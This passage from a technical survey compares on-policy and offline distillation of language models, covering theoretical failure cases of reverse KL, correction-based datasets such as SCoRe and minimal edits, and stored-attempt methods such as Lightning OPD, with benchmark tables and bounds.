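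With a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, ordinary on-policy distillation raised average accuracy on three competitions from 41.3% to 46.8%. Ignoring the tokens with extreme penalties gave 47.7%, and applying forward KL to them instead gave 49.0%. The complete method, which also uses beginnings written by the teacher, reached 49.9%. Extreme penalties thus make training less stable, but the student can still learn from the tokens that receive them.

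### When the objective prefers the worse student

Training on rollouts can select the wrong student even with perfect feedback at every token. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) proves this for the common case in which training compares possible students on attempts that the current student wrote.

The puzzle of making 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1 can illustrate a simplified version of their construction. In 1% of its attempts, the teacher starts with 8 − 3 = 5, which makes 24 unreachable. With 5, 2 and 1 left, it almost always plays 2 + 1 and chooses 5 + 2 only once in 100 million times. Training can produce only two students.

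- The careless student opens with 8 − 3 in 99.99% of its attempts, then plays exactly like the teacher.
- The careful student opens exactly like the teacher. In the 1% of attempts that reach {5, 2, 1}, it plays 5 + 2 with probability 99.99%.

If both students always solve the puzzle after any other opening, the careful one succeeds in 99% of attempts and the careless one in 0.01%. The table shows each student's total reverse KL from the teacher per attempt.

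| Student | On its own attempts | On the careless student's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Careful | 0.18 | 18.4 |

If training starts with the careless student, almost every attempt reaches {5, 2, 1}. The careful student looks four times worse on these attempts because of a board that it would rarely reach and that nobody can win from. Training therefore keeps the careless student, whose next attempts lead to the same board. Saving all the old data, as DAgger does, doesn't help. DAgger's guarantee still holds, but the careless student is the best single student on the collected data.

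Liu and colleagues prove that the failure also occurs with forward KL, with mixtures of forward and reverse KL, and with capped losses. Their proof assumes that each round picks the best student from a fixed set. A language model changes gradually and could often learn to avoid the bad opening without getting worse elsewhere, so the result shows that the failure is possible, not that it is typical.

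Their correction reduces the weight of a state when the student under evaluation would reach it less often than the student that wrote the attempt. It also caps each student's total loss on an attempt at 1. For the careful student, the board {5, 2, 1} then has a weight of about 0.01, so its loss is about 0.01 against 1 for the careless student. With the teacher's full distribution at every state, the corrected algorithm guarantees

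$$D(\hat\pi) \;\le\; c\,B\left(D^\star + \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $D(\hat\pi)$ is the chosen student's reverse KL over whole attempts, $D^\star$ is the lowest value any student can reach, $|\Pi|$ is the number of possible students, $n$ is the number of attempts and $c$ is a constant. The factor $B$ limits how much of the disagreement can come from rare, very bad attempts. It can grow with the length of the solution, so the bound does not remove the effect of the horizon.

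In general, no algorithm can improve on the order of this bound. But if the teacher provides only its probability for the token the student chose, the amount of data needed can grow by a factor as large as the number of possible tokens. Suppose the teacher assigns one of 1,000 tokens a much higher probability than the rest. Its full distribution identifies that token immediately, but checking one token at a time may take hundreds of attempts.

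That worst case seems far from ordinary practice. Li and colleagues found that scoring only the sampled token worked about as well as comparing up to 64 tokens. Their student and teacher already shared a small set of likely tokens that accounted for 97% to 99% of each model's probability, so the student did not have to search for the teacher's choice.

Liu and colleagues also show that learning this way does not require the student's rollouts. Their offline method takes traces that the teacher wrote and chooses the student with the lowest capped loss:

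$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\left\{1,\; \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_{i,t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_{i,t})\big)\right\}.$$

In the puzzle, the careless student has a loss of 1 on every trace. The careful student has a loss of 1 only on the 1% of traces that reach {5, 2, 1}, so the method selects it. Its guarantee is of the same order as the online guarantee. Without the cap, a few traces with very large losses could again make the method choose the wrong student.

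A trace also shows the teacher's preferred token directly, because the teacher chose it. An offline method can therefore reach a comparable guarantee even with only the teacher's probabilities for the tokens in the trace. This requires the stronger assumption that no possible student is vastly more likely than the teacher to write any given response. In the example by Zhang and colleagues, offline learning failed because the teacher rarely showed a method the student could learn. That example violates the assumption because one of the student's two methods was a wrong one that the teacher never used.

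## Can a fixed dataset be made to cover the model's mistakes?

A fixed dataset can include the student's mistakes if a developer collects the student's attempts once, before training, and adds corrections or a teacher's scores. Foster and colleagues proved that a teacher's own traces can be enough when the student can represent its teacher, so covering the student's mistakes should matter most when the student can't do this or when traces are scarce.

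What the student learns from such data depends on whether the labels come before or after a mistake. Take the puzzle of making 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1. Labelling the starting numbers with the step 8 × 3 teaches the student to avoid the dead end after 8 − 3. If the student has already written "8 − 3 = 5", the label "that leaves at most 15, so go back" teaches it to recover.

| Dataset | States it contains | Who labels them | What goes out of date |
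|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with backtracking | The trace author's steps, including errors | The trace author | Nothing, but the student's own errors may be missing from the start |
| Attempts corrected at the first error | The student's steps, with errors replaced | A teacher or editor, at the error | Corrections of errors that the student no longer makes |
| Rewritten expert solutions | Steps close to the student's own, guided by the solution | The starting student, with the solution in its prompt | The style, as the student's own style changes |
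| Expert traces weighted by difficulty | Expert steps and the student's correct attempts | The expert and an answer checker | Little, because sampling continues during training |
| Stored attempts with teacher scores | The student's steps, including errors | A teacher, at every token | The attempts, as the student's choices change |

### Traces that keep the mistake

Stream of Search, a 2024 project, trained a small model on written-out searches for number puzzles of this kind, including failed branches. The model solved more puzzles than one trained only on direct solutions. Reasoning models now write long solutions with their own checks and restarts, which human experts rarely do. In *Didactic to Constructive*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) give this difference as one reason fine-tuning a reasoning model on expert solutions makes it worse.

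Training on long solutions from a reasoning model can also make a small student model less accurate. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Templates*, fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on 5,383 solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 27.9% to 19.2% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 44.4% to 33.7% at 1.5 billion and from 50.4% to 43.7% at 3 billion. The experiment didn't separate the effects of backtracking, length and difficulty, but it shows that such solutions don't reliably teach a small model to reason.

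Another problem is that ordinary SFT on such traces trains the student to write the mistake as well as the retraction. A developer can leave the mistaken steps out of the loss, as on-policy expert corrections do with the student's turns, so that the student is trained to recover from the mistake but not to make it.

### Correcting the student's first error

In *From Correction to Mastery*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) build their data from the student's own errors. Their method, SCoRe, trains agents that solve problems by writing and running code. After initial behaviour cloning, the student attempts new problems. When an answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest faulty step and replaces it, and the student continues from there. The teacher repeats this up to five times, and the student then trains on the attempts that end in a right answer.

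The table gives average scores on eight mathematics and question-answering benchmarks. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 51.7.

| Student | Behaviour cloning | SFT on corrected attempts | Then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.3 | 41.9 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.5 | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3 | 40.2 | 47.5 |

Training on corrected attempts added about 3 points, and reinforcement learning added 5 to 7 more. The reinforcement learning starts each rollout just before the student's original error. The student gets the largest reward for a correct final answer. If the answer is wrong, it gets a smaller reward for making the teacher's correction, or an even smaller one for only avoiding the original error.

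Lyu and colleagues argue that their corrections reduce the growth of errors from $H^2$ to $H$. Their proof assumes that the student rarely disagrees with its teacher in the states the student itself reaches. But the corrections are based on the student's attempts before retraining, and the retrained student may reach other states. The corrected attempts also no longer include the errors, so they show the student how to avoid a wrong step but not what to do after one.

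### Fitting expert solutions to the student

When no model can solve a problem, a human solution may be the only source of correct steps. Mendes and colleagues rewrite such solutions using two copies of the starting student, an ordinary copy and an informed copy that has the solution in its prompt. The ordinary copy proposes each token. If the informed copy assigns that token at least a set probability, the program keeps it. Otherwise, the informed copy chooses the token. In the ticket problem, the ordinary copy might propose "74" after "6 × 14 =", and the informed copy would probably replace it with "84". The result reads much like the student's own work and fills in steps that the human solution skipped.

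However, the informed copy can skip steps by jumping to a result it has already seen. Mendes and colleagues therefore train the student towards the informed copy's predictions and away from those of a third copy, which sees only the solution's intermediate results. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, the method raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts by 10% to 25%. The Qwen2.5 student learned from 417 problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts. Rewarding right answers gives almost no training signal on such problems. But the program replaces many of the student's wrong steps, so the data contain few of the states that follow them. The program may also miss some wrong steps, since Maniparambil and colleagues found that a model with the solution in its prompt hardly reacts to errors.

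Wu, Pan and colleagues keep the beginning of the expert's solution and have the student write the rest. To decide where to cut, they have the student finish the problem several times after each expert step and record how often it succeeds. The success rate tends to rise over the first few steps and then drop sharply, so they cut at the drop. They keep the combined solution if its answer is right. Training on the original QwQ solutions had made the three students worse. Training on the modified ones brought their average accuracy back to 28.1%, 44.6% and 51.5%, only 0.2, 0.2 and 1.1 points above the untrained models.

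Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, leave the expert's text alone and change how much it counts. If the current student solves a problem in a share $\zeta$ of its attempts, the expert solution gets the weight

$$W = W_{\min} + (1-\zeta)(W_{\max} - W_{\min}).$$

With limits of 0.2 and 1, for example, the weight is 1 for a problem the student never solves and 0.4 for one it solves three times out of four. The student also trains on its own correct attempts, while its wrong attempts serve only to measure difficulty.

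A 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 13.5% on six mathematics benchmarks after plain SFT and 27.7% with the full method. Without any rollouts it still reached 25.1%, because the method also gives less weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability and limits how far the student moves from the starting model. Over 80% of the gain therefore did not require rollouts. With a 7-billion-parameter student, the full method beat the best alternative by only 0.3 points.

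### Training on the corrections alone

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) directly compared fixed and refreshed corrections in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*. They trained Qwen3-32B to follow six kinds of instructions about its reasoning, such as reasoning in another language, using only capital letters or staying under a word limit. The procedure resembles SCoRe but makes much smaller corrections.

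1. The model writes an attempt.
2. An editor, which is a script or GPT-5 depending on the instruction, finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible. The average correction is shorter than two tokens.
3. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor checks the continuation.
4. The process repeats until the attempt complies. The program discards attempts that still fail after ten rounds.

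The offline version collects these attempts once, from the starting model, and trains on the corrected tokens. A KL penalty on the rest of the text keeps the student close to the starting model. The online version does the same but keeps collecting new attempts from the student as it trains. The SFT baseline uses the same attempts as the offline version but trains on all of their tokens. All versions train a rank-64 adapter. The table shows how often the models followed the instructions and their accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems used to check whether they kept their mathematical ability.

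| Test | Untrained | SFT | Offline edits | Online edits | SFT on GPT-5's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained instructions | 13% | 40% | 87% | 97% | 92% |
| Trained instructions, new kind of prompt | 21% | 57% | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| Unseen instructions | 2% | 5% | 68% | 34% | 63% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 61% | 61% | 57% | 59% | 43% |

On the trained instructions, online editing gained 84 points over the untrained model. SFT on the corrected attempts accounted for 27 of those points, confining the loss to the corrections added 47, and refreshing the attempts added 10. Refreshing added 17 points in a second model, Nemotron. SFT does poorly because the corrections are short. If a 2,000-token attempt needs five corrections of two tokens each, they make up 0.5% of the tokens in the loss, and nearly all the rest is text the model would have written anyway.

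Without the KL penalty, the offline version still followed 85% of the trained instructions, so the penalty doesn't explain that version's lead over SFT. But removing the penalty lowered compliance with unseen instructions from 68% to 30%.

Online editing did much worse than offline editing on unseen instructions, even with the same penalty. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that once the student stops making its most common errors, its new attempts focus training on what it has left to learn in the six familiar tasks, while the fixed data still contain the starting model's full range of errors. The online results on unseen instructions varied widely between runs (standard deviation 9 points).

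Formatting is easier to check than reasoning, and these corrections, like SCoRe's, remove the error from the text. A further experiment, which comes closer to testing recovery, used online edits to teach the model to draft an answer, review it against the user's requirements and revise it if necessary. When a prompt had one requirement of a kind seen in training, the model met it 96% of the time, compared with 85% for the original model. But among 631 drafts that broke a requirement, the model detected the fault and revised the draft in only 18% of cases, and 62% of those revisions succeeded. It therefore repaired about one faulty draft in nine, mostly because it failed to detect the fault.

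### Scoring stored attempts once

On-policy distillation needs the teacher to run throughout training. Wu, Han and Cai (2026) avoid this in *Lightning OPD*. They fine-tune a student on a teacher's solutions, have it write one attempt per problem, and store the attempts with the teacher's log-probability for every token. Training then uses the ordinary score $A_t$, reading the teacher's log-probability from storage and recomputing the student's at each step. Failed attempts stay in the data, so this method covers states after mistakes, unlike the correction methods.

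The stored version matched or beat live distillation on average in mathematics, and came close to it or beat it in programming. The GPU-hours exclude the initial SFT.

| Student and measure | After SFT | Live distillation | Stored attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 47.6% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 32.6% | 41.8% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPU-hours | | 72 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 50.8% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
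| Qwen3-8B, programming | 40.8% | 44.2% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPU-hours | | 120 | 30 |

A naive version, which takes SFT data from one teacher and scores from another, does worse. When Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions for the 8-billion-parameter student, using QwQ-32B instead of Qwen3-32B to score the student's attempts lowered AIME'24 accuracy by 6.8 points with stored attempts and by 3.7 points with live distillation. Live distillation of a student that had learned from QwQ-32B's solutions reached 66.5% with QwQ-32B's scores and 65.0% with Qwen3-32B's, so QwQ-32B isn't simply a worse scorer.

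After SFT, the student writes in the style of the teacher that produced its SFT data, and a different scorer penalises that style as well as real errors. If the student keeps generating new attempts during training, they gradually take on the scorer's style, but stored attempts keep the old one. *Lightning OPD 2.0* (2026) estimates the part of the disagreement between student and scorer that recurs with particular tokens and contexts, and subtracts it from the scores. This raised mathematics averages by 3.1 and 1.0 points for two students whose SFT data came from a teacher other than the scorer.

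The theory behind the method limits how far the stored update can differ from the live one:

$$\|g_{\text{live}} - g_{\text{stored}}\| \;\le\; G\,\sigma_A\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)}.$$

Here $g$ is the average update, $\pi_0$ is the student that wrote the attempts, and $G$ and $\sigma_A$ limit the size of the gradients and scores. The $\chi^2$ term measures how much the student's distribution over whole responses has changed. It starts at zero, so the two updates agree at first.

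The bound quickly becomes uninformative as responses get longer, because small changes per token multiply. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that $\chi^2$ is at least $e^K - 1$, where $K$ is the student's total KL divergence from $\pi_0$ over a response. With a divergence of 0.005 per token over 4,096 tokens, the square root of $\chi^2$ is at least 28,000. The actual updates may still be close to each other, because Wu, Han and Cai found that the probabilities of individual tokens changed little, and training lasted only 150 steps, enough to use each stored mathematics attempt about twice.

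### When one stored number is too little

Sun and colleagues applied the same method to agents that answer questions by searching over several turns. They trained a 4-billion-parameter student with each of two teachers, each time using the same teacher for SFT and scoring.

| Average F1 score (overlap with the correct answer) | After SFT | Live distillation | One stored score per token | Several stored probabilities |
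|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini as teacher | 47.8 | 49.6 | 44.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-32B as teacher | 45.2 | 48.4 | 42.1 | 49.5 |

With one stored score per token, the student ended up worse than before distillation. A stored score specifies how probable the recorded token should be but not what should replace it. Suppose the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the teacher gives them 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49, and the recorded token is the first of these. The student can match the teacher's probability for that token by flattening its whole distribution, for example to 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21. The score is then zero, even though the student gives the second token 29 times the teacher's probability. In live training, the student would eventually sample the second token and get a penalty.

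Search agents had more of these corrections to make. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, 27% of recorded tokens in search had scores below −0.4 at the start of training, compared with 13% in mathematics. The student's predictions became much flatter during training, which fits this explanation, but Sun and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the flattening caused the lower scores.

Their remedy stores the probabilities of several likely tokens at selected positions, plus one entry for all the others. Training on the same stored attempts with these labels slightly outperformed live distillation. With the Qwen3-32B teacher, it took 13.8 GPU-hours instead of 146. So the missing labels caused the failure, not the age of the attempts. The live method scored only sampled tokens, so a live version with the richer labels might have done better still.

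### How soon stored attempts go stale

Kang, Galim and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncOPD*, measured the effect of age by training a 4-billion-parameter student on attempts from progressively older versions of itself. Reverse KL did better than forward KL on fresh attempts but deteriorated faster as the attempts aged, and forward KL eventually overtook it. Much of the deterioration came from storing the student's side of the score as well as the teacher's. With both sides stored and no limit on the size of updates, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by about 3.7 points each time the attempts' age roughly doubled. Recomputing the student's side reduced the drop to about 0.4 points.

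*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* reports the most extensive comparison of stored and live attempts, covering 17 pairs of student and teacher. The student wrote the stored attempts before distillation began, and in most pairs it had not had prior SFT on the teacher's solutions. Both versions used the same problems, loss and length limits. Mathematics accuracy, measured over the whole of training, was higher with stored attempts in 14 pairs. At the last step, the differences ranged from 13.1 points in favour of stored attempts to 2.6 points in favour of live ones.

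The stored attempts did best when student and teacher shared few of their likely tokens. In those pairs, the live student's attempts grew longer and moved further from anything the teacher would write, and in some pairs accuracy collapsed. The stored attempts therefore led partly because live training was unstable, and a more stable live method might do as well. Live attempts helped when the two models were similar, and when the student was an untuned base model, whose first attempts were too poor to learn from.

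The same paper reports that training on the student's stored attempts worked better than training on the teacher's stored solutions in both pairs tested. This may not reflect a benefit from the student's own states, because the test used reverse KL. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* found that reverse KL can work badly on teacher-written text where forward KL does not.

Refreshing the student's attempts thus accounts for little of the benefit in most of these experiments. It contributed 10 of the 84 points gained with minimal edits on trained instructions, and nothing on average in the mathematics tests of stored attempts. Including the student's errors in the data at all probably matters more, but the size of that effect is uncertain because the large gains also depend on better labels or on confining the loss to the corrections. SCoRe's gain of about 3 points from SFT on corrected attempts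 is a rough guide for agents. A developer with a competent student could reasonably start with one batch of its attempts, labelled in detail, and collect another only when the student's errors have changed.
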